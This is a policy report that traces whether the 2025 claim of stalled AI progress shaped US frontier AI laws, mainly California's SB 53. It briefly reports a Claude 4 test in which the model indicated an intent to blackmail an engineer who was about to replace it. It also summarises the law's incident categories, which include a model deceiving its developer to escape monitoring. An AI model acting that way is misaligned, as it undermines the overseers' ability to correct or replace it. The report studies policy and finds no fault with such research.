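# Did the 2025 claim that AI progress had stalled influence US frontier AI laws?

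## The slowdown claim and how to tell whether it influenced a law

In 2025 California and New York enacted the first US laws on the most advanced AI models, and Republicans in Washington tried to block such state laws. Over the same months, many commentators came to believe that AI progress had levelled off, or that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks, was no longer near. This report calls these beliefs the slowdown narrative. Two White House advisers publicly endorsed the claim about AGI.

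The slowdown claim could plausibly have mattered. Supporters of the new laws based much of their case on what future models might do, so a legislator who didn't expect models to improve had less reason to vote for the laws. Whether the claim did matter has to be judged from particular decisions, and six are worth examining: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, President Trump's December 2025 executive order against those laws, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the federal government's turn in 2026 towards testing new models.

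A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. SB 53 defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Preemption is federal action that overrides state law or bars states from enforcing it. The moratorium, a proposal Congress considered in mid-2025, would have halted enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual defence bill, to which Congress often attaches unrelated measures. In New York, a chapter amendment is a change to a passed bill that the governor negotiates as a condition of signing and the legislature enacts afterwards.

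### GPT-5 and the argument for a plateau

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, introduced GPT-5 as "a significant step along the path to AGI". On the day of the release, 7 August 2025, Goldman (2025) asked in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* whether the model would keep the company ahead of its rivals. Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 mislabelling a map of the United States and complained that they missed the "personality" of the older models, as Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in *Is AI hitting a wall?*, a Financial Times article. Part of the trouble was a fault in the switch that GPT-5 uses to send each question either to a quick model or to a slower one that "reasons" before it answers. The switch broke for part of a day, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *GPT-5's rocky launch road* (2025).

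GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on several coding tests, and clearly worse than a rival, Grok 4, on a set of puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. A broken switch does not explain these scores, which Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, reported in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* the day after the release. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, concluded that "just scaling up is coming to an end". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, announced, "My work here is truly done." The headlines followed within two weeks. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* contrasted the letdown with company heads' recent promises, including Mark Zuckerberg's remark that superintelligence was "now in sight".

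The slowdown claim rested on an argument about scaling. For about five years, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had built better models by using more data and more computing power, and the gains came so regularly that people in the industry spoke of scaling laws. Heikkilä and colleagues gave two reasons to think this approach was reaching its limits. The companies had already used the free training data on the internet, and each generation of models needed far more hardware and electricity than the last. GPT-4 needed several thousand Nvidia chips, while GPT-5 needed hundreds of thousands by some estimates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, saw diminishing returns from models that learn from text alone, although he expected more from systems that learn from video. Altman told reporters that chatbots were "not going to get much better". He also told them that the underlying models, whose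 progress is more relevant to AGI than that of chatbots, were "still getting better at a rapid rate".

The weak point in the argument is that GPT-5 was not much bigger than GPT-4, so one can't infer much about bigger models from its performance. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had each multiplied the computing power used in the main training phase by roughly 100, but that the step to GPT-5 had not. OpenAI had aimed for a cheap, widely usable product.

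Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, another newsletter piece from that August, added a second objection: critics were comparing GPT-5 with models only a few months old, but GPT-4 with much older models. The research organisation METR has a measure that covers the whole period, an estimate of the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The figure was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete read this 33-fold rise followed by a 27-fold rise as a relative slowdown. But the first rise took 34 months and the second took 29, so the task length doubled slightly faster in the later period, about every six months instead of nearly every seven. Tests that show a stall often have a ceiling. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores rose from 44 percent for GPT-3 to 86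 percent for GPT-4, so later models could gain at most 14 points. In support of the critics, METR also found that AI-written code that passes automated tests often needs a good deal more work before anyone can use it.

Business news contributed to the same mood. In a study by Project NANDA at MIT, 95 percent of organisations saw no effect on profit and loss from their formal AI projects, despite investment of $30 billion to $40 billion, Fortune (2025) reported on 19 August. Two days later, a columnist in Fortune (2025) wrote that investors who sold because they took the study as an indictment of AI as a whole had misread it. The study also found that workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without permission. A company's failure to profit from a chatbot is weak evidence on whether a stronger model could contribute to a catastrophe,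 though people often confused the two questions that month.

AI progress did not stall. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, called GPT-5 itself "somewhat above-trend", as Transformer reported the day after the release. By 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at developing ways to exploit security flaws that the US government saw national security risks in it, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But no governor or senator could foresee Mythos in the autumn of 2025, and the claim that progress had stalled could still have influenced their decisions even though it was false.

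### The claim reaches the White House

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, published a long post on X on Saturday 9 August, two days after the release. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* carried the main points, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it with approval in *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks disputed a prediction, which he attributed to "Doomers", that one leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave all others behind and become a superintelligence. He countered that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising. He called the situation "Goldilocks" and said predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, described the post as widely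 discussed.

Sacks did not write that progress had stopped. "None of this is to gainsay the progress," he added, and he allowed that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Readers took away the line about AGI, but his argument was about how evenly capability was spread among companies, and it is compatible with five companies all improving fast. That argument has little bearing on a law about catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone kill 50 people can do so whether or not four rivals are equally good.

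Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was blunter the same month, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Both advisers were later involved in the December 2025 executive order.

People who disagreed with Sacks predicted that the belief that AI had stalled would influence policymakers, a forecast that can be checked. Altman had long defended releasing better models gradually so that institutions could adjust. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published by Transformer in mid-August, argued that this had worked, and that the debate on AI regulation would have looked very different without GPT-4, o1 and o3. It warned that GPT-5 might undo this because the public now thought a slowdown inevitable, "and policymakers will no doubt pick up on that", which would make preparation for transformative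 AI seem less urgent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly feared in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that key decision makers in Washington would get a false impression of stalled progress and make "some very poor decisions". As evidence, he quoted Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, who said that within days "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him about GPT-5's failure.

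Kasten's anecdote is decent evidence that the talk had reached Washington, but not that it had changed anybody's decision. If the forecast was right, people who had earlier leaned toward regulation should have vetoed bills, weakened them or made preemption easier after August 2025.

Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". Their main example was the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Washington had threatened tighter export controls on it, but soon after Sacks's post, Trump struck a deal to restart sales. Obsolete pointed to the same sequence. But Transformer's issue of 8 August, the day before Sacks posted, already mentioned a backlog of licence applications that was holding up H20 shipments to China, so the government was reopening that trade before the slowdown narrative spread widely.

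Mowshowitz made the general form of this objection, though it is somewhat at odds with his own warning. He noted that the administration had put the market share of American chips first for months, and had struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates well before GPT-5. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time," he wrote. He described people in the administration as "already determined to go down this path", with GPT-5 as their latest talking point. Both of his positions can be true, since the narrative might sway undecided legislators without changing the White House's position. But they predict different things about different people, so we can tell which one applies only from the record of each decision.

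### Opposite conclusions from the same disappointment

Some people who believed in a slowdown wanted more regulation, although the forecast depended on all of them wanting less. Said Kaymakci, a career coach and consultant, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025) that GPT-5 had exposed "a plateau in technical development" and that legal action was overdue. Kaymakci argued that if Altman had oversold AGI to investors, that came close to securities fraud, and that a collapse would hurt ordinary savers because so much of the stock market depended on AI. OpenAI had also withdrawn older models without warning, which disrupted the work of people who relied on them. Kaymakci asked for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a federal board with power to pause or recall dangerous systems.

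Those demands overlap heavily with what people who fear fast progress ask for. Kaymakci also considered the possibility that the sceptics were wrong and AGI was near. He found this "even more alarming", because a company that could not manage a product launch should not manage AGI. He reaches the same conclusion either way, so his argument depends less on the plateau than the headline suggests.

Marcus's version was vaguer. In a New York Times essay, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* quoted in early September, he wrote that the strategy of merely making AI bigger had failed and that many things, "from regulation to research strategy", needed rethinking. He still thought AGI was possible, and estimated that it was something like eight to fifteen years away. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a more developed case for acting on present harms. It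 argues that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people. On that view, doubt about AGI leaves governments with one less excuse for failing to act on those harms.

To judge whether a remark about GPT-5 in a hearing transcript supports Transformer's forecast, one has to check whether the speaker was arguing for or against the law, and what kind of law it was. The slowdown claim most weakens the case for rules justified by catastrophic risk from future models, and has little bearing on rules about chatbots and children.

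### Four tests

A governor's decision to sign a bill is a single case with no control group. Political scientists study such cases by process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of a hypothesis. Building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, Collier sorts evidence into tests according to whether a hypothesis must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

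Passing a hoop test is necessary for a hypothesis to survive, but not sufficient to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to confirm a hypothesis, but not necessary, since a suspect found holding a smoking gun is presumably guilty but a suspect without one may be guilty too. Collier uses "straw in the wind" for evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient and only slightly changes the odds. He uses "doubly decisive" for evidence that is both, which is rare.

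Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone drugs a stable boy with opium in a dish of curried mutton. Only a member of the horse trainer's household could have put curry on the menu that night. The curry is therefore a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began in that household, and the theory that an outsider named Simpson was behind it fails a hoop test.

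Four questions apply this to the slowdown narrative.

1. Was the decision still open when the claim spread? This is a hoop test. A choice that everyone with power over it had settled before 7 August 2025 cannot owe anything to the reception of GPT-5. "Open" has to mean open in practice, since a signature can be a formality. There is one complication: Marcus had published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022, so an earlier decision might reflect an earlier round of the same argument. That would need its own evidence.

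2. Is there a documentary trace? A trace is an appearance of the slowdown argument in the record of the decision: a lobbying letter, testimony, a bill analysis, a floor debate, a signing statement. Finding one shows that the argument reached the people involved. By itself it is a straw in the wind, because people put all sorts of arguments into letters.

3. Did a pivotal actor rely on the claim? A pivotal actor is a person whose choice could have changed the outcome, such as a governor with a veto. Here a smoking gun is possible. The best would be a change of position after August 2025 for which the actor, preferably in private, gave the slowdown as the reason. A public statement is weaker, since politicians pick the reasons that will persuade.

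4. Do rival explanations suffice? A rival explanation is a cause other than the slowdown narrative that could account for the same outcome: pressure from donors, party loyalty, a belief in states' rights, a promise from the year before. If one of these was in place before August and was enough to produce the result, the narrative was not needed.

In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier endorsed the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. A governor may veto a bill both because donors oppose it and because it no longer seems urgent. If a rival explanation is enough to account for the result, it is fair to conclude that the narrative did not change the result, though it may still have made the decision more comfortable.

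An invented case shows how the tests combine. Suppose a legislature passes a bill in June that would make AI developers publish safety plans, and the governor vetoes it on 20 September with a message that "recent models suggest there is no hurry". The decision was still open in August, the message is a trace of the slowdown claim, and the governor is pivotal, so on these facts alone it looks like a clear case of influence. But if the governor had vetoed a nearly identical bill the year before, and the same companies had opposed both, that rival explanation is enough to account for the veto, and the line about recent models is rhetoric.

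Suppose instead that the governor's office had told the bill's sponsor in July that the governor would sign, that the companies' position had not changed since, and that a staff memo of 25 August recommended a veto because "the urgency has gone". The companies' steady opposition could not explain why the governor changed position between July and September. The memo could, and it would be about as strong as evidence of political influence gets. If the veto had instead come on 20 July, before the slowdown claim, the claim could not have influenced it, whatever the governor said afterwards.

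Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly. In the Holmes story, an odd surgical knife is a smoking gun if one thinks such knives are very rare, and a straw in the wind if one thinks they aren't. Similarly, how much the governor's veto message proves depends on how far one trusts veto messages.

Real records most often don't mention the slowdown claim at all, and how much that counts as evidence depends on whether the people involved would have mentioned it if it had influenced them. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) advises researchers to ask first how the record came about, and whether the people in question had reasons to document their motives or to hide them. If they had reasons to hide them, a gap in the record does not refute the theory. Lobbying on frontier AI laws fits that description fairly well. Transformer's sources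 said in early September 2025 that opponents of SB 53 raised their objections mostly in the office of its author, state senator Scott Wiener, and seldom in public articles. Even so, the private objections that Transformer listed were needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, and none was that AI progress was slowing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are even that the narrative influenced a decision, and that without influence the public record would show no trace of it. If real influence would leave a trace nine times in ten, finding none cuts the probability of influence from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If it would leave a trace only four times in ten, because most of the persuading happens in offices, the probability drops to about 38 percent. That is moderate evidence against influence, and finding no trace in several kinds of records,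 such as letters, debates and a signing statement, is stronger evidence than finding none in a single record.

How much to discount silence should also differ from person to person. Heikkilä and colleagues noted that expectations of AGI underpinned the $500 billion valuation OpenAI was discussing in August 2025. A company in that position had good reason not to tell a legislator in writing that AGI was far away, and perhaps not to use the argument at all. A governor looking for grounds to veto a bill, or a senator looking for grounds to block one, had every reason to use the argument publicly, so their silence is stronger evidence that the claim didn't influence them.

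## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Legislators had weakened the bill early that month, so its wording and whether it would become law were still undecided when the slowdown claim spread. SB 53 therefore passes the first of the four tests. Newsom's signature was the opposite of what Transformer and Mowshowitz had feared. If the claim had an effect in California, it was most likely on the September amendments.

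### From a veto to a law

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the rules. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offences. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

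The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length from Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but would not accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom had therefore said publicly that regulation should depend on evidence about where AI was heading, and if he had wanted a reason to veto a second bill a year later, he could have cited the reception of GPT-5.

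After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers more broadly, and that independent third parties evaluate models. It called the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control "unclear but growing". It also recommended legal thresholds that the state could easily revise, "given the rapid pace of technological and societal change in AI".

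Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's log of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025). For its first six months, the bill covered only protections for employees who reported dangers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for universities and start-ups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, and in July its official subject line was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". On 8 July, three weeks after the working group reported, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. In a press release, his office argued that the companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

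On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee toughened the bill further over the tech industry's objections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The committee added yearly independent audits from 2030. John Bennett, who prepared its analysis of the bill, defended the audits by saying that "a teacher would not allow students to grade their own exams". The committee also added fines of up to $10 million, gave developers 24 hours to alert the authorities to an incident that put lives at imminent risk, and lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

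Seven weeks later, on 5 September, the Assembly amended the bill to remove the audits and the largest fines. The changes were so extensive that Assembly rules required a second committee hearing. The privacy committee approved the new version on 11 September, and the full Assembly approved it the next day. The Senate gave final approval early on 13 September.

| Date in 2025 | Body | Yes | No | Not voting |
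|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 September | Assembly | 59 | 7 | 14 |
| 13 September | Senate | 29 | 8 | 3 |

Some records have slightly different totals. Bloomberg Law reported 9 to 0 for the 16 July vote. A Senate floor analysis, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), has 45 to 7 for the Assembly vote, with a note that the roll call was not yet available. Assembly members can add votes after the first count, which probably explains both differences.

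### What the law requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. If the company and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if they could, and how it uses outside evaluators. It also explains how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers, set during training, that make up a model) from theft. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the possibility that one evades the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

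A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send summaries for internal models confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

Frontier developers of any size must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. These incidents include theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

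The law recognises only three ways a model could cause a catastrophe. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user. The law protects employees whose job is to manage these risks from retaliation if they report dangers to the Attorney General. It also keeps CalCompute, though that depends on funding from the legislature.

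SB 53 does not set a safety standard. Companies "will be defining their own safety protocols", said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, and the law then holds them to what they have published. Supporting such a law takes less confidence in rapid progress than supporting SB 1047. If AI had levelled off, companies would have little new to report and reporting it would take little effort, while if progress had continued, the state would hear about new dangers earlier. Bennett made a similar case with a passage from the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led: early action on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared for "sudden leaps in AI capabilities". A legislator could consistently believe in a slowdown and vote for SB 53, so the yes votes are weak evidence of what legislators believed.

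### Who asked for the September amendments

Wiener told the privacy committee on 11 September that since July he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", meaning the governor's office (CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, likewise credited negotiations with Newsom's office and stakeholders. Bennett's second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the September hearing, lists many changes that he said legislators had made "to address opposition concerns".

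Wiener and Billen wanted votes, so they had reason to present the changes as a sensible compromise, and their accounts don't prove anyone's motives. But the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and a coalition of technology trade associations had put their requests in writing on 12 July, almost four weeks before GPT-5's release, so those requests can be compared with what they got.

| Provision | Version of July | Version of 5 September | Trade associations' position on 12 July |
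|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Outside assessments mentioned only "if any" |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million, no duties below it | $500 million, light duties below it | No test based on a developer's size |
| Maximum fine | From $10,000 to $10 million, by intent and danger | $1 million, scaled to severity | 60 days to correct a violation first |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | No unchecked power for the Attorney General |
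| Contractors who report dangers | Protected as employees | Not protected | Contractors not to count as employees |
| What counts as one catastrophe | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident | The July wording is contradictory |
| False statements about risk | No exception | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Liability only for intent or recklessness |

The match is closest on the Attorney General's power. In July the associations spent several paragraphs on it, insisting that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law. In September an amendment replaced the power with a yearly review. Someone who thought AI had stalled might also have seen no need for a definition that could change quickly, but Bennett kept his reason for wanting a review, and it assumes continued progress. His reason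 was that as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm.

Some smaller changes also match the July letter. The associations had asked for the definition of catastrophic risk to exclude, among other things, publicly available information, federal operations and harm to which a model did not materially contribute. The September version excludes all three. The associations had also wanted cyber threats and theft by deception removed from the definition, but the September version only narrowed the wording on those.

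The cut in the maximum fine is less of a retreat than it sounds, because the July figure of $10 million applied only to a company that knowingly broke the law in a dangerous way more than once. An unknowing and harmless violation, such as a late report, carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The September version has a single ceiling of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and no grace period. The associations promptly complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". A belief that catastrophe had become less likely might explain the lower fines for dangerous violations, but it can't explain the higher ceiling for trivial ones.

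The published letters do not explain the higher revenue threshold. The associations argued in July and September against any threshold based on a developer's size, and the working group had also cautioned against them. The original $100 million figure had appeared in a proposal that the AI company Anthropic published on 7 July. Wiener explained that he did not want to burden start-ups as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI. Bennett listed the increase among the concessions to opponents, but did not say which opponent wanted it.

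The slowdown narrative explains it no better. David Sacks had argued that capability was spreading evenly among companies, which would be a reason for the law to cover more of them. In one respect, the amendments did this. Under the July version, a company with revenue below $100 million had no duties, even if it trained a frontier model. Under the September version, it must publish basic information and report incidents. People who had stopped worrying about frontier models would be unlikely to have added duties for the small companies that build them.

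Dropping the audits fits the slowdown narrative best, but the main complaint about them predated GPT-5. The audits would have begun only in 2030, so their value depended on what models would be like by then. In July, Bennett had cited a projection that by 2030 developers would train some models with 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2023. A negotiator who no longer expected such models would have had good reason to drop the audits. But in March 2025, commenters on the working group's draft had already called the field of outside evaluation immature, and the privacy committee chose 2030 to give the field time to grow. The trade associations had also asked in July to disclose no more than "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any", wording that implies such assessments would stay voluntary.

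Billen told the committee that the final amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. That is a fair description of the new duties on small developers, but the group had strongly favoured independent evaluation, so dropping the audits moved the bill away from the advice of Newsom's experts. Industry pressure explains the removal of the audits better than anything in the group's report.

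The privacy committee strengthened the bill in July, after the associations had sent their letter, but Wiener gave them much of what they wanted in September. GPT-5 came out in between, but bargaining near the end of the legislative session is enough to explain the timing. Wiener's bill was about to reach a governor who had vetoed its predecessor, and that governor's staff were now in the negotiations. A governor has the most leverage over a bill's wording just before it reaches his desk, because the author can still change the text and knows that a veto would delay the bill by another year.

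Negotiators kept the bill's computing threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and left the state's first incident report due in January 2027. If they had been acting on a belief that progress had stalled, they would likely have targeted these provisions, which depend most on progress, by raising the threshold or postponing the report.

### The committee's analysis before and after GPT-5

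Bennett prepared the committee's analysis both times, and his passages on the pace of AI are identical. He wrote that "progress in this area is rapid" for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help. He also wrote that AGI developers were in a race and that "the finish line may not be far away", and he cited Sam Altman's remark that AGI could be "a few thousand days" away. His example of a strong recent model was OpenAI's "recently released o3", which came out in April. He did not mention GPT-5, which had been out for five weeks by 11 September.

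Bennett gave doubts about AGI one subordinate clause in each version. He granted that "some experts are skeptical that these vaguely-defined milestones are imminent or even attainable", citing Cade Metz's New York Times article of 16 May 2025, "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". The sceptical view was therefore already in the committee's July analysis, three weeks before GPT-5 came out, and it got the same amount of space after the release.

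Bennett evidently reread this part of the text in September and saw no reason to revise what he had said about AI progress. Unchanged text can mean that nobody reread it, and he was in a hurry. The amendments had gone into print late the week before, and CalChamber's lobbyist thanked the committee at the hearing for the quick turnaround. But Bennett edited sentences close to the passages on progress. In July he had written that some models were getting better at "certain" cyberattacks, and in September he dropped the qualifier. He also corrected an account of an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 4. The July version said the model "blackmailed the engineer" who was about to replace it, and the September version said it "indicated an intent to blackmail" him. The first edit makes AI sound slightly more dangerous, and the second slightly less.

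In July, the opening summary began with the dangers, saying that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic". In September, that sentence was gone, and the summary began with the history of SB 1047 and the veto. This is weak evidence of influence, because Bennett more likely made the change to fit in a list of the amendments, which the second hearing was about, than because alarm had faded. The body of the analysis kept the full discussion of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

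This is at most weak evidence against influence. A staff analysis is the one document that every committee member has before the vote. If legislators or lobbyists had been telling Bennett that GPT-5 changed the case for the bill, he would probably have added a sentence about it, if only to rebut them.

### What supporters and opponents wrote

Anthropic joined the bill's registered supporters between July and September. In its letter to the committee, the company called federal regulation the ideal, but warned that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that, without the law, laboratories with increasingly powerful models would have growing incentives to cut back their safety work to compete. So an argument about the pace of AI entered the record after GPT-5, in support of the bill. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make this argument. By its own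 account, it already did most of what the bill would require, so the law would hold its competitors to similar practices.

In a joint letter, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the September version unless Wiener amended it further. They thanked him for the changes so far and listed five complaints.

1. The bill singles out large developers. Small ones can also build "hugely influential and potentially risky models", and the associations gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.
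2. It does not say clearly enough that a developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified.
3. Reports on internal models could expose trade secrets, and could help criminals or foreign adversaries if the state failed to protect them.
4. It creates special whistleblower rules for one industry, although existing law already protects people who report unsafe practices.
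5. The fines are out of proportion to technical errors, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

The first complaint depends on AI being dangerous. The associations wrote of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and said that the bill failed to address them. Adding that AI progress had stalled and the risks were remote would have undercut their lead argument. They may not have been asking for broader regulation, since a rule based on risk could well have exempted some large companies' models, and CalChamber had used the same argument against SB 1047. Even so, the associations had the most to gain in Sacramento from the slowdown claim, and five weeks after GPT-5's release they based their case on AI posing real risks.

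The Chamber of Progress, another tech industry association, came closest to the slowdown argument in a July letter. It complained that the definition of catastrophic risk included "hypothetical scenarios that may not reflect real-world AI capabilities or threats", and that some of the misuse developers would have to plan for was "speculative or unrealistic". The Chamber thus doubted what AI could do at the time, but it also described AI as a rapidly evolving field, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. GPT-5 did not influence the letter, which was written before the model's release on 7 August.

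### The hearing and the floor

Only a few legislators spoke at the hearing on 11 September. Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, was the most sceptical, and she began with a remark that could have led to a discussion of AI progress: "We don't know what we don't know where this is really going." She asked how legislators could be sure they would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that the bill was light, and that the reaction would be far harsher if a disaster happened with no rules in place.

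Dixon then asked what the worst case was and whether it included the destruction of the human race. Wiener mentioned weapons of mass destruction, attacks on banks or the electric grid, and cybercrime on a huge scale. Dixon didn't dispute these examples, but asked whether bad actors would obey the law, whether those with revenue below $500 million would escape notice, and why the big platforms had not taken a position. Wiener said he could not speak for the platforms. Joe Patterson, another Republican, asked how the law would apply to companies outside California, and Wiener answered that it covered anyone who did business in the state.

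Nobody mentioned GPT-5, a plateau or doubts about AGI. Dixon's silence is more telling than the trade associations'. She was looking for weaknesses in the bill, the claim that AI progress had stalled was widely reported, and using it carried no risk for her. When she pressed Wiener on catastrophe, an obvious point to raise was that the technology had stopped improving. The opposition witnesses spoke for only a few seconds each, and CalChamber's lobbyist referred members to the joint letter.

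The Senate's final vote gives even less evidence of anyone's reasons. Wiener began by saying that he would be happy just to vote. He listed a few of the amendments in one sentence and asked for a yes vote, and nobody else spoke. A few minutes later, according to CalMatters' transcript of the session, *Senate Floor* (2025), the presiding senator congratulated her colleagues on their stamina at 1:30 in the morning.

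A related doubt came up in the Assembly on 12 September, during debate on SB 57, a separate bill about the cost of data centres to people who pay electricity bills. Assembly member Gregg Hart said many analysts were warning that the rapid construction of data centres "may outpace demand", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2025). If the centres then closed early, ordinary customers would have to cover the cost of connecting them to the grid. Hart was talking about demand for computing rather than the abilities of models, but his concern was close to the talk of an AI bubble that followed GPT-5, and he used it to argue for more state scrutiny.

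Jeff Gonzalez, a Republican, opposed SB 57 because his district had 20 percent unemployment and he wanted to attract data centres. He still voted for SB 53, according to the partial roll call in FastDemocracy (2025). Legislators evidently did not treat AI bills as a single question about how fast the technology was moving.

### Why the "no" votes rose

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May and 29 to 8 in September, but the two versions were very different. The eight votes against the later version are therefore not good evidence that senators had become less worried about AI. The May version protected whistleblowers and planned a computing cluster. The September version imposed public disclosures, incident reports and fines on some of the state's richest companies. The Senate had not voted on any of those duties before, and CalChamber opposed the bill.

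Party explains much of the rest. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists all ten Republican senators as voting yes in May. On the night of the final vote, several bills unrelated to AI also passed by exactly 29 to 8. They included the bill immediately before SB 53, on public financing of election campaigns, and the one immediately after it, on a sales tax for Bay Area transit. GPT-5 can't have been the reason for the votes against those bills. The totals don't identify the eight senators who voted no, but a fair guess is that they were mostly the same Republicans each time, opposing a run of Democratic bills on taxes and regulation.

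The privacy committee allows a cleaner comparison because it voted on the full regulatory bill both before and after GPT-5. Support rose from ten votes to twelve, and opposition rose from none to one. The September version was weaker, which may have won over some of the five members who hadn't voted in July. Still, support would not have risen if the committee had lost interest in the dangers of frontier models.

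### What the private talks could still change

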